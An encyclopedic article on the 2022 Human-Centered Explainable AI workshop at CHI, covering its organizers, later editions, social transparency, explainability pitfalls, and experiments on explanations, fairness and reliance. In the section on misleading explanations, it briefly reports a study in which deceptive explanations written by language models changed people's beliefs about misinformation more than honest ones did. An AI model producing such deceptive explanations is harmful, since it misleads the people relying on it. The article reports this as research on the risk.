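# The 2022 Human-Centered Explainable AI Workshop at CHI: "Beyond Opening the Black-Box of AI"

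## What the workshop was and how it ran

The 2022 Human-Centered Explainable AI Workshop, subtitled "Beyond Opening the Black-Box of AI", was an online meeting of researchers on 12 and 13 May 2022. It was part of CHI, the ACM Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems. CHI is the main academic conference on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. The workshop was the second in a series that has run every year since 2021. It covered explainable AI (XAI), research on giving people understandable information about how an AI system behaves and why. The eight organizers argued that an explanation has to suit the person who needs it and their reason for asking, so showing how an algorithm works is not enough to make an AI system explainable.

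### Explainable AI and the black box

A bank that screens loan applications with a short list of written rules can tell a rejected applicant which rule led to the rejection. Many AI systems are harder to explain. Most of them use deep learning, which adjusts a very large number of internal values until a model gives good answers on examples. Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues note in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, their proposal for the 2022 workshop, that even experts find such models hard to understand. A model whose inner workings people cannot readily follow is called a black box. Opening the box means disclosing how the model works or how it reached an output, which is usually called algorithmic transparency.

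A local explanation covers one decision, for example by listing the details that counted most against a loan application, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Some models are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. For the others, researchers produce a post-hoc explanation, an account constructed after the decision. Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and others built a system that gave post-hoc explanations in plain English for an AI agent's moves as it played the computer game Frogger. Such explanations can make sense to an onlooker without describing the computation that chose the move.

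An explanation can therefore be faithful to the model but useless to a person, or useful but unfaithful. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) treats the shift from faithfulness to usefulness as what separated human-centered XAI from technical XAI.

The plainest reason CHI took up explainable AI is that whether an explanation is useful to a person is a question for human-computer interaction. Ehsan and Riedl had introduced the name "human-centered explainable AI" in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) for an approach that begins by understanding who the human is. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a book chapter that the organizer Q. Vera Liao co-wrote, adds that the audience for explanations had changed. Data scientists first wanted explanations so they could understand their own models, but later people in many fields needed them before they would trust and adopt AI. Yet machine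 learning researchers still designed most explanation techniques, and critics complained that these researchers relied on their own intuition about what people needed. Human factors specialists, some of them regulars at CHI, had relevant experience because they had long studied over-trust in automated aircraft and cars.

There was also a political reason. Ehsan, Mara and colleagues' proposal for the first workshop, *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI*, quoted a European expert group's view that people should be able to demand a suitable explanation whenever an AI system significantly affects their lives. The 2022 proposal restated this more strongly, as a right to explainability, and credited it to the European Parliament. The earlier wording is more careful because it reports a recommendation.

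### The 2021 edition

The organizers had expected about 30 people at the first workshop, held online at CHI 2021, and had set a limit of 40. More than 100 people from over 14 countries attended, and their backgrounds included machine learning, public policy, law, psychology, design and data visualization. The organizers received more than 50 submissions and accepted 24. Tim Miller, a computer scientist known for bringing findings from the social sciences into XAI, gave the keynote.

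When Ehsan and colleagues proposed a second edition, they singled out three of that year's discussions. Participants had argued over how to evaluate XAI systems, tried to define what "human-centered" means in different settings, and looked for design guidelines on accountability that a practitioner could act on. On evaluation, AI researchers tended to score explanations with computed measures such as fidelity (how closely an explanation matches the model), while other studies measured people's trust, satisfaction or performance at a task. Participants also left the organizers with some darker topics, including the deliberate use of explanations to induce over-trust, and "ethics washing", in which a company claims to care about AI ethics only for the sake of appearances.

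### The organizers

ACM CHI's *Accepted Workshops & Symposia* for 2022 lists the workshop as W11, with eight organizers. Ehsan, the lead organizer in 2021, was a doctoral candidate at the Georgia Institute of Technology who worked on explanations for people without AI training. Riedl, a professor there, researched storytelling and common sense in AI. Liao, who had moved from IBM since the first edition, studied human-AI interaction at Microsoft Research in Montreal. Hal Daumé III, of the University of Maryland and Microsoft Research, worked on language processing and the social harms of computational systems.

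The other four came from outside mainstream AI research. Elizabeth Anne Watkins, at Princeton University, had trained as an organizational sociologist and studied the unnoticed human work that keeps algorithmic systems going. Philipp Wintersberger, Andreas Riener and Carina Manger studied how people deal with automated vehicles. Riener was a professor at the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt in Germany, and Manger, who had degrees in psychology and human factors, was a researcher there. Wintersberger's affiliation in the official list is TU Wien, though his biography in the proposal still places him at a research centre in Ingolstadt.

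Watkins, Manger and Daumé were new and added a sociologist to the team. Three members of the 2021 team were no longer listed: Martina Mara, a professor of robopsychology in Linz; Marc Streit, who worked on data visualization at the same university; and Sandra Wachter of Oxford, the team's only legal specialist, who worked on the law and ethics of AI.

### The plan for 2022

The organizers called for papers of up to six pages, excluding references, on who needs explanations, why they need them, or in which fields of application. They wanted work that would "operationalize" the human-centered approach by turning it into methods, measures or design rules that people can apply. Their suggested questions ranged from evaluation methods that would transfer between settings to the incentives that lead companies to put growth ahead of safety, and included how designers might prevent both deliberate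 manipulation and unintended harm. They especially invited contributions from the Global South. Every accepted paper was promised a presentation slot, provided that one author attended and registered for at least a day of the conference.

CHI 2022 was a hybrid event, held in New Orleans and online, but the workshop's organizers chose to go fully virtual. One reason they gave was the pandemic, because health risks, unequal access to vaccines, closed US borders and visa restrictions would have kept people away. They also agreed with AccessSIGCHI, a group that campaigns for accessibility in the field, that hybrid events put remote participants at a disadvantage. Another reason was the strong attendance from the Global South when the workshop was held online in 2021. The organizers offered prerecorded talks and archived sessions for participants with poor connections.

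Because the workshop was online, it did not have to take place during the conference week. CHI's main dates, 30 April to 5 May, coincided with the end of Ramadan and with Eid, and the organizers explained a year later that they had scheduled the workshop after both. Some of the 30 virtual events on the official list also took place outside the conference week, as early as 13 April.

The proposal set out two sessions on consecutive days, each from 13:00 to 17:00 US Eastern Time. The first day would open with half an hour of introductions and an hour-long keynote, followed by video presentations of papers, a long poster session, and an optional "happy hour" with games such as a scavenger hunt at home. About a third of the accepted papers would get full presentations and the rest short poster slots. Talks would run on Zoom and discussion on Discord, a chat platform where the 2021 participants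 had kept a community going, so that conversations could continue after the talks.

The organizers planned the second day as a 90-minute panel of invited experts from different disciplines, followed by 90 minutes of work in groups of at most six. In one proposed exercise, "papers from the future", each group would imagine a future problem or opportunity in XAI and write the title and abstract of a paper about it. Each group would then have three minutes to present its results. The organizers reported that this exercise had already led to real papers.

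### What is known to have happened

The official list confirms the two dates, but the hours are less certain. Microsoft (2022) listed the workshop in a schedule of its researchers' events at CHI, but only on 12 May, from 09:00 to 12:00 US Central Time, which is earlier and shorter than planned. The organizers had said they would settle the final time with participants, so they may have changed the hours later, or the listing may be incomplete.

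Instead of a conventional keynote, the organizers held a "fireside chat" with the Princeton psychologist Tania Lombrozo, consisting of a short talk and a long question-and-answer session. Lombrozo studies why people seek explanations and what makes one satisfying. In one well-known set of experiments, participants chose between possible diagnoses for a patient with two symptoms, and many preferred a single disease to a pair of diseases even when the pair was more probable. The finding is relevant to XAI because people may accept a short, tidy explanation even if it is inaccurate. Lombrozo and Liao were also among the presenters of *Human-Centered Evaluation of Explanations*, a tutorial at the computational linguistics conference NAACL the same year.

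The workshop also had three paper sessions, according to the organizers' later account. "Concerns and Issues" was the first session in the series devoted to the problems of explanations, including their use to manipulate people. "Trust and Cooperation" covered how users of AI systems perceive and engage with explanations, and "Human-centered explanation design" covered ways to tailor explanations to individuals. The 2021 sessions had been more general, covering end-user involvement, explanation design and theoretical frameworks.

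The only attendance figures are the organizers' combined totals for the first two editions, which had over 220 participants from over 18 countries and over 110 submissions. Subtracting the 2021 figures leaves roughly 120 participants and 60 submissions for 2022. The true values could be higher or lower, because every figure used is given as "more than" some number. The participant estimate fits the 100 to 125 that the organizers had expected. The number of countries for 2022 cannot be worked out, since people from the same country may have come in both years.

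The organizers' published accounts leave out the names of the 2022 panelists, the number of accepted papers and the full list of titles. Individual papers can be traced where their authors posted them with the workshop's name on the first page. *Creative Uses of AI Systems and their Explanations* (Benk, Weibel and Ferrario, 2022), which presents a case study from the insurance industry, is one example.

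### Results and later editions

A year later, the organizers wrote that the community had become more diverse and that the conversation had matured, from a general case for user-centered methods in 2021 to subtler problems that only a human-centered view brings out. They were applying to hold a third workshop, which gave them a strong reason to describe the second as progress. The session titles somewhat support their description, at least on the choice of topics.

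The most tangible product was a special issue on human-centered XAI in the journal *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems*. The journal had accepted the idea before the 2022 workshop took place, and in their proposal for that workshop the organizers credited it to the first edition. The second edition could contribute papers, since the timetable allowed the organizers to invite contributors with strong submissions to expand their work for the issue. The organizers later listed the issue after their description of the 2022 meeting, though it was not a result of that meeting alone.

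The series continued at CHI every year, and its themes changed with the technology. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues (2023) presented the third edition as a "coming of age" and called for practical interventions. They also planned a track for 90-second videos to attract artists and activists who seldom write academic papers.

By the fourth edition, the workshop's question had changed because of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues (2024) asked whether opening the black box was still a realistic goal for such models. The fourth edition took place in Honolulu on 12 May 2024, according to *More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024), a paper for that edition.

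ACM CHI (2024) scheduled the fifth edition for 26 April 2025. Its topics included hallucinations (false statements that language models produce) and the role citizens might play in explaining public-sector AI. The sixth took place in Barcelona on 13 April 2026 and focused on AI agents, which plan a series of steps and use tools with real consequences. Its organizers wrote that even their own expanded frameworks did not fit such systems well, because users need to understand a whole chain of possible actions, whereas older systems gave a single output. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026), from that workshop's proceedings, argues that people who delegate work to agents need less routine interaction with them but more communication for oversight. Of the eight organizers of 2022, only Ehsan and Riener were still on the team.

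In the 2022 proposal, the organizers also said they would explore turning the workshop into its own conference if enough participants were interested. Earlier workshops had grown into FAccT, the ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, in this way. The organizers asked the community about the idea again in 2023. In 2025 the series was still a CHI workshop. ACM CHI (2025) listed the sixth edition as one of 69 workshops, with two 90-minute sessions.

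## Who an explanation is for and what it is for

The organizers argue that algorithmic transparency is not enough, for three reasons. People need different things from an explanation, they want explanations for different purposes, and they use AI within organizations, where colleagues, rules and the fear of blame affect what they do with its advice. If these premises hold, a company could disclose everything about a model and still leave its users without the explanation they need. How much transparency an explainable system still requires is a separate question.

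### Who, why, where and when

In their proposal, Ehsan and colleagues divided the problem into four questions. The "who" is the person who needs the explanation, such as a data scientist, a regulator or an end user. In their example of an automated vehicle, engineers, sales agencies, policy makers and drivers all need different forms of explanation. They did not spell out the differences, but an engineer investigating a needless stop would want to know which sensor reading triggered the brakes, while a driver might only want to know whether to take the wheel.

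The "why" is the purpose of an explanation. One person may want to check that a system is fair, and another may want to know what caused a result or how the system handles private data. A person's purpose can also change from one day to the next, so their job title does not determine what they need. The "where" is the field of application or the setting.

The organizers thought that researchers had paid too little attention to when explanations are given. Most systems present an explanation with the decision or shortly afterwards, and there were no general principles for choosing between immediate and later review. In some time-critical work, people may be unable to use an immediate explanation. The organizers imagined a physician who might look at a diagnostic AI's explanations during a stressful shift and again later, with time to reflect. They cited a study in which how receptive physicians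 were to a disease-risk model varied with stress and fatigue. That study was about the model's output, so it supports the point about explanations only indirectly.

There is more evidence on who an explanation is for. *Sensible AI* (2022) summarizes research in which people's experience with machine learning gave them expectations that led them to use explanations too much or too little. The demands of their jobs and tasks also affected how much they took in. Developers can miss these differences if they design for people like themselves. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, recommended that they draw instead on what philosophers and psychologists know about how people select and judge explanations.

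### One term with several meanings

The groups who need explanations also disagree about what "explainable" means. The organizers call this "interpretive flexibility", meaning that different groups can hold different interpretations of the same thing at once. They borrowed the term from the social construction of technology, a theory about how social groups shape technologies and their uses. In XAI, some communities use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably, while others treat explainability as the broadest of the three.

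*Systematic Literature Review* (2025) collected 15 distinct definitions of XAI from research on AI in education. One requires that humans can understand a machine's decisions, but others require only that human experts can understand the results. A school could therefore satisfy one of the expert definitions with a display that none of its pupils can understand. Another definition adds the aims of increasing trust and promoting accountability.

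The organizers proposed to set out systematically what each group means by the term instead of imposing a single meaning. They also proposed to consider those differences when choosing methods and measures.

### The firewall case

The premise about organizations draws heavily on work that Ehsan did for a large technology company and later described in The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*. The company had built an AI system to help security analysts manage firewalls. People open firewall ports and forget to close them, and these accumulate until they become a security risk. The system was accurate and explained its recommendations in technical terms, but the analysts hardly used it. The team's director assumed the solution was a better model or better-worded explanations.

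Ehsan interviewed, surveyed and observed the people involved, and concluded that the problem was who would be blamed for mistakes. Analysts would suffer the consequences if they followed a bad recommendation, and they had no legitimate way to contest the system's advice, so they found it safest to ignore the system. Explaining the algorithm more clearly would not have solved either problem.

The analysts wanted to see what colleagues had done with similar recommendations, when and why. Ehsan named this "social transparency". Once the team added a version of it, analysts no longer felt they were taking the risk alone, and by Ehsan's account engagement "shot through the roof".

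This is the author's own account of a successful intervention, with no usage figures or outside check. Ehsan had also held design sessions with the people involved, and being consulted may have made analysts more willing to use the tool. The case is good evidence that a technically transparent system can fail for reasons outside the model, but weaker evidence that the record of past decisions solved the problem.

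### Colleagues' decisions as part of the explanation

*Expanding Explainability*, a related study by Ehsan, Liao and colleagues presented at CHI 2021, gives more detail on what such a record does. It used an invented sales scenario instead of the firewall tool. The researchers first ran four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies, who settled on four items of information about earlier users: who did what with the AI's advice, when, and why. They then interviewed 29 people who used, designed or built AI systems. Eight worked in sales, and most of the others worked in cybersecurity or healthcare.

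Each participant played a salesperson quoting a price for software. The AI recommended $100 and listed the factors behind it, such as costs and sales quotas. After naming a price and rating their confidence, participants saw how three colleagues had handled similar recommendations. One, a director, had sold below cost to keep a customer during the pandemic. Participants then gave a final price and a new confidence rating.

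| | Before the colleagues' records | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean price | $110.70 | $73.80 |
| Mean confidence (out of 10) | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Of the 29 participants, 26 lowered their price and 24 became more confident. Some said they now trusted the AI less and themselves more, a difference that a single confidence score doesn't show. Of the four items, participants ranked what colleagues had done and why well above who those colleagues were and when they had acted.

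These numbers show that the information influenced people, but cannot show that it improved their decisions. The scenario had no correct price, there was no comparison group, and the researchers had written the colleagues' comments themselves. Ehsan and colleagues described the study as formative, meaning it was intended to develop the idea, not evaluate it.

Interview participants also worried about privacy and surveillance, having too many comments to read, and whether busy colleagues would write them. Several feared groupthink. That risk is hard to separate from the benefit, because participants found it reassuring that someone senior had already made the same choice, and an analyst reassured in this way may stop checking whether the senior colleague was right.

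The researchers defined an explanation broadly, as an answer to a why-question, so a colleague's discount can count as one even if it explains nothing about the AI. "Why did the model recommend $100?" is a question about the model, whereas the answer to "Why should I accept $100?" may depend on a client's budget, which the model has no data about. Algorithmic transparency can answer the first question without answering the second. The argument against relying on it is therefore strongest where people have to act on a recommendation, and weaker where they only want to know how the system produced it.

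### The "Who in Explainable AI" experiment

Ehsan and Riedl suggested in *Human-centered Explainable AI* that the "who" could be tested directly by giving the same explanation to two groups with different backgrounds. Ehsan and six co-authors did so in *The Who in Explainable AI*, posted in July 2021. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) reported the full results, from 96 students taking a university AI course and 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming.

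Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and depending on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them. The first gave reasons in plain English. The second only announced each action, such as moving right. The third displayed unlabelled numbers, its estimates of how good each available action was. Participants then ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, on their own confidence in each robot's ability, and on their willingness to give it a second chance after a failure.

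The robot that gave reasons did best overall. Its odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times those of the robot that announced its actions, whose odds were 2.66 times those of the robot that gave numbers. The AI students preferred reasons to announcements on all five measures, but people without an AI background had a clear preference between the two only on friendliness. In their written comments, they said they valued the announcements as confirmation that the robot was doing what it said.

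AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, yet rated the robot that displayed them as more intelligent than the one that announced its actions. Many believed they could use the numbers to find faults, although the numbers could not show why the robot valued one action above another. Some people in the other group took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they could not understand them. The researchers called this an explainability pitfall because they had not meant to mislead anyone.

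The experiment supports the premise that background affects how people perceive an explanation. It does not show that the groups needed different explanations, because participants only ranked the robots and never had to use what they learned. The groups were similar in age and education, but they may have differed in other ways, such as general familiarity with technology. The results are also a reason not to simply give each audience what it likes, since the AI students overestimated what they could do with the numbers.

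### Whether an explanation must be true to the model

All three robots in the experiment picked the action with the highest estimated value, but the most popular one did not describe this process. Its plain-English reasons were post-hoc, like those in the Frogger system, and included a joke about winning at life that participants enjoyed.

Outside a game, an explanation that suits its audience but misdescribes the model can do harm. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that the reason was a short employment history when the model had relied on the applicant's postcode. The applicant might then spend a year fixing the wrong problem, and a regulator might overlook discrimination. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) warned of a related danger, that XAI may lead people to trust systems that no one has shown to be trustworthy.

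In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) defended explanations that do not draw on a model's inner workings. They pointed out that people tell each other their thoughts without knowing which events in the brain correspond to them. They judged an explanation by whether the user can act on it, for example by changing an input, contesting a decision or learning when to use the system.

This answers only part of the objection. Advice to change an input is useful only if the change would alter the output, so an explanation that people can act on has to be right about how the system behaves, even if it leaves out the computation. Someone debugging or auditing a model needs more than that. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged this in their robot study, where they suggested a display that would let users expand each plain-English reason to see the numbers behind it.

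Explanations can be simplified to some extent. *Sensible AI* summarizes research finding that end users form a more accurate picture of a system when an explanation covers more of it, and that this matters more than whether every detail is exact. But a simplified explanation must still describe the system. The objection shows that usefulness cannot replace fidelity, but it does not support the view the organizers criticized, that fidelity is enough.

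### Whether a common standard is possible

If each audience receives its own kind of explanation and each community keeps its own definition, it is hard to say that one system is more explainable than another. A company could also pick whichever definition its product already meets. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on the field's open problems, favours defining the terms "once and for all" by comparing how researchers now use them and judging each proposed definition against agreed criteria. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to put foundations before ad hoc methods, finds that the field still has no consensus on what an explanation is. Even the common kind that lists the features behind a decision has no accepted formal definition.

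The organizers endorsed a call for the whole community to define metrics together, though they also asked what might go wrong if everyone used the same ones. The call came from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey whose single definition of explainable AI allows for different audiences. The definition begins with "given an audience" and requires an AI to explain its workings in a way that audience can easily follow. Gilpin and colleagues likewise based the requirements for an explanation on its function, its users' existing knowledge and the information available to produce it. With requirements like these, a regulator could apply the same test to every lender and still expect a bank to give auditors and applicants different explanations.

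Explanations can thus be tailored to an audience and still meet a common standard, but that standard cannot rest on the audience's needs alone. *Position* also notes that explanation methods sometimes contradict each other. If two methods give different reasons for the same loan refusal, finding out which is correct requires testing how faithfully each reflects the model, not just knowing what the applicant needs.

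### What large language models changed

In February 2023, a high-school student related to Ehsan asked whether ChatGPT could help with homework. To find out, Ehsan had it summarize a paper by Ehsan and Riedl. The summary was fluent, but it named the wrong authors and invented the publication details. It also added a third dimension, "cultural", to a framework that had only two, and Ehsan nearly missed the mistake.

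Ehsan and Riedl used the episode to argue that opening the black box was becoming a less realistic goal. The companies behind the main chatbots did not let outsiders inspect the numerical values inside their models. Even if they had, a model's hundreds of billions of values would have meant nothing to most people. Knowing what activates a particular artificial neuron would not have helped the student decide whether to rely on a summary.

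They proposed three alternatives that do not require access to the model:

- **Social transparency.** An organization can attach a record of colleagues' decisions to any AI recommendation, however opaque the system that made it.
- **Probing with further questions.** A second system breaks the user's question into smaller ones whose answers are easier to check. Invented answers to these are a warning about the main answer.
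- **Showing the "seams".** Seams are mismatches between the conditions that designers assumed and those in which people use a system. A loan officer in South Asia, for instance, could learn that the model's training data came from North America.

The argument about access applied to the commercial services of 2024, and a company could remove that obstacle by publishing its model. The point about the student would still hold, because however well specialists understand a model's internals, someone has to turn their findings into advice that a student can use. But the student could also benefit from an inspection without reading it, if it led the developers to correct the model, so the difficulty of explaining internals to the public is no reason to stop studying them.

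Language models also made it practical for users to reply to an explanation, an idea older than current chatbots. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) described explanation between people as a two-way process and noted that people want to customize and contest AI explanations. *Explanations as Dialogues* goes further and criticizes human-centered XAI itself, because most of its researchers still study fixed displays such as charts and summary panels. It proposes that they study the whole exchange, including follow-up questions, the timing and tone of replies, and what the system does when the user doesn't understand.

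One of its scenarios concerns Margaret, who is 72 and uses an app to manage her medication. The app advises her to raise a concern with her doctor. When she asks what caused it, the app replies with blood-pressure averages and a medication adherence score of 61%. The figures are correct, but they confuse her, and she says nothing at her next appointment. In another scenario, an AI tutor gives a student called Kimi the same correct algebra explanation three times without finding out which step she has misunderstood. Both scenarios are composites based on earlier research. They illustrate how a correct explanation can fail, but they don't show how often this happens or whether a better conversation would prevent it.

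A third scenario shows that conversation can also make fidelity harder to judge. David tells a travel assistant that he likes the outdoors and is travelling with a child. When he asks about its recommendation, it replies that it chose family-friendly parks because of what he had said. David cannot tell whether his preferences determined the choice or whether the assistant put the reason together afterwards. He is satisfied with the answer and does not question it further.

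## How explanations can mislead people

An answer that satisfies a user like David, and so ends his questions, may serve the system's designer better than it serves him. The 2022 session "Concerns and Issues" covered this risk and the fact that explanations don't solve every problem. One accepted paper took up a closely related question, and the researchers who wrote it later tested their ideas on 600 people.

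### Dark patterns and explainability pitfalls

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for an interface carefully built to trick its users. *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to explanations. In one example, a booking site starts a countdown on a guaranteed price as soon as a customer opens the explanation of a recommendation, so that the customer closes it and books. In another, a shop claims that it has too little data to explain a recommendation until the customer has placed an order. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues invented these designs to provoke discussion, so they don't show how common such tricks are.

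*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, reports an online experiment in which deceptive explanations written by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

Explainability pitfalls, unlike dark patterns, cause harm that nobody intends. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) introduced the term before the workshop. Its main example was the robot experiment, whose designers had included the unlabelled numbers only as a baseline. The journal version (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) pointed out that someone who knew that numbers can make a system seem intelligent could add manipulated ones to win trust, which would turn the pitfall into a dark pattern.

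Because the two differ in intent, an outsider often can't tell them apart. In one design that Chromik and colleagues described, a system uses a large number of factors but shows the user only a few, introduced with a phrase like "factors such as". The list leaves out the user's relationship status. The designer might have shortened the list to avoid overwhelming the user or to hide that sensitive factor, and the screen would look the same either way.

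Intent is even harder to establish in organizations. Ehsan and Riedl say that a company's incentives may produce the intent behind dark patterns, but can also lead well-meaning designers into pitfalls. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) likewise traces deceptive explanations to organizational priorities, technical limits and human biases as well as to malice. A more practical test is whether a company keeps the shortened list after its own trials show that it misleads people. If it does, it can no longer call the effect an accident. Ehsan and Riedl also reject lack of intent as an excuse, because users may never find out that an explanation affected them.

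### Ethics washing and the pressure to adopt

In their 2022 proposal, Ehsan and colleagues asked how to hold the makers of explainable AI (XAI) systems accountable and prevent "ethics washing". Explanations are well suited to ethics washing because a company can add an explanation panel without changing the model or reducing its errors. Customers and regulators can see the panel, but they learn the error rates only if someone measures and publishes them.

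The proposal gave no examples of the "perverse incentives" that put growth and adoption first, but it is easy to see how they could do harm. Suppose a company rewards a team for the share of AI recommendations that users accept. An explanation that raises acceptance will then look like a success, even if users are also accepting more wrong recommendations. This could happen without anyone on the team intending to deceive users. The firewall case has a similar problem, because we cannot tell from a rise in engagement whether analysts closed the right ports.

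Ehsan and Riedl criticized the assumption behind such targets, that users who accept a system's output come to trust it and that trust leads to adoption. They wanted designers to ask first whether the system deserves trust. They acknowledged that market pressure discourages this, and suggested appealing to managers' self-interest, for example by having them imagine the worst possible headline about their product.

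### The workshop paper's framework

AI recommendations can be wrong or unfair, so people often propose that a human make the final decision, with explanations to help them catch mistakes. *On the Relationship Between Explanations, Fairness Perceptions, and Decisions* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2022), a paper accepted at the workshop, breaks this proposal into steps.

An explanation first affects a person's perception of procedural fairness, meaning whether they believe the AI reaches decisions fairly. That belief then affects reliance, or whether they accept or override each recommendation. The resulting decisions determine distributive fairness, which is greater when error rates are more similar across demographic groups.

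The step from explanation to perception had the most evidence. Several studies had found that people's views of a system's fairness change when they learn which information it uses, especially if that includes gender or race. These views also depend on people's own ideas about fairness, such as what they think of affirmative action. In 2020, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built explanations that closely matched a model's behaviour but misled people about its use of sensitive information, by pointing to legitimate factors that were correlated with the sensitive ones.

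Evidence also suggested that reliance on AI can improve or worsen distributive fairness. Call workers who screened reports of child maltreatment were less likely to follow an AI's advice when it was wrong. But in a different risk-assessment task, people who used an AI showed more bias against Black people.

Schoeffer and colleagues assumed that people who think a system is fair will accept more of its recommendations, whether or not they should. Researchers had seldom studied this link between perception and reliance. If they are right, an explanation that gives too favourable an impression of the system would lead people to accept bad advice, and one that gives too poor an impression would lead them to reject good advice.

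The paper also marked three relationships as "brittle": the model may not predict the truth well, the explanation may not reflect the model, and the person's knowledge of the task may be wrong.

In an invented example of how the steps can go wrong together, a bank's AI assesses 100 city applicants and 100 farm workers, all of whom would repay a loan. It wrongly recommends refusing 10 city applicants and 30 farm workers, because it misreads seasonal incomes.

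| Invented example | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer's fairness rating (out of 5) | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong refusals the officer overturns | 2 city, 16 farm | 1 city, 4 farm |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 8% city, 14% farm | 9% city, 26% farm |
| Gap between the groups | 6 points | 17 points |

The explanation accurately lists income and savings as inputs to the AI. The loan officer finds this reasonable, rates the system as fairer and checks fewer refusals. Perceived fairness has doubled, but the gap in errors has almost tripled.

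This is why Schoeffer and colleagues argued that a "right to explanations" is not enough to ensure fair, accountable and transparent use of AI. A law can oblige the bank to give a reason, but the officer and the applicant may both accept the reason without learning that the system fails farm workers more often. Chromik and colleagues also worried that a bare legal duty to explain could produce something like the cookie settings on many websites, which are so tedious that people give up. The right is still useful, because a refused applicant who learns that income was the reason can at least point out that the bank misread it. But someone still has to compare error rates to discover that the system fails farm workers more often than other applicants.

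### Professors and teachers: the later experiment

The workshop paper described a study with human participants as work in progress. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) reported an experiment on the same question in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, which they presented at CHI 2024. They recruited 600 people online, who each read 14 short biographies and decided whether each one described a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each biography, and participants earned a small bonus for every correct decision. The task resembles part of online recruitment, where software infers people's occupations to decide who should see a job advertisement.

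The researchers randomly divided participants into three equal groups. One saw only the recommendations. The other two also saw the words that had counted most towards each recommendation, highlighted in colour. One of these groups saw highlights from a model that used task-relevant vocabulary such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other saw highlights from a model that used words associated with gender, including pronouns and "husband" or "wife", but also "dance" and "engineering". The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so every participant received the same recommendations. They also used simple models to make sure that the highlighting accurately reflected how the models made their recommendations.

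The AI was right about eight of the 14 people. Its six mistakes all followed the stereotype. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. The researchers left out the opposite mistakes because those are less common in practice.

| | No explanation | Task-relevant words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Mean perceived fairness (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
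| Gender gap, teachers taken for professors | 19.0 points | wider | narrower |
| Gender gap, professors taken for teachers | 19.3 points | wider | 9.7 points |

Neither kind of explanation made people more accurate, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57%, about the same as the participants.

Highlighting gendered words made the AI seem much less fair, and people overrode it more often. The difference from the task-relevant group was 4.5 percentage points, according to Gallaga's University of Texas article about the study, *When Should Humans Override AI?* The extra overrides were no better at correcting the AI's mistakes. Participants became more willing to change "teacher" to "professor" for a woman whether or not she was a professor.

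The gaps in the table reflect different error rates for women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of the men. Gendered highlighting halved this gap by lowering the error rate for women and raising it for men. Task-relevant highlighting, though more reassuring, widened the gap because it reduced these errors much more for men than for women.

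Some of this evidence is weaker than it appears in the summary. Several of the individual changes that narrowed the gap, such as the rise in correct overrides for women, fell just short of statistical significance. The participants were also members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, and a more knowledgeable recruiter might do better.

The experiment supported the main conjecture that people who see an AI as fairer rely on it more. Participants who gave the AI the lowest fairness rating overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave it the highest. Both correct and mistaken overrides were more common at lower ratings, so a low rating did not indicate that a participant could tell good advice from bad. The researchers asked about fairness after the task to avoid influencing people's decisions, so some participants may have rated the AI as unfair because they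 had already rejected much of its advice. The result therefore does not prove that perceived unfairness caused the overrides.

The results also supported the broader hypothesis that explanations are an unreliable way to make decisions fairer. The workshop paper had stressed misleading explanations, but in this experiment honest explanations alone widened the gap. The explanation that made people distrust the AI complicated the hypothesis, because it spread errors more evenly without improving people's judgement. A company that measured only the gap would call this an improvement, although the participants had mostly replaced some mistakes with others.

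Schoeffer and colleagues concluded that telling people whether a model uses gender is useful only if that is a good reason to override it. A model can ignore gender and still make more errors about women, and in some cases using gender makes the outcomes fairer. They suggested that designers might instead show decision-makers the system's fairness properties. In the invented bank, designers would tell the officer that the AI wrongly refuses farm workers three times as often as city applicants.

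### When explanations reduce overreliance

Explanations do not always increase overreliance, which is accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking the advice against what they stand to gain, so an explanation should help when it makes checking easier. To test this, they had people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation was easy to check.

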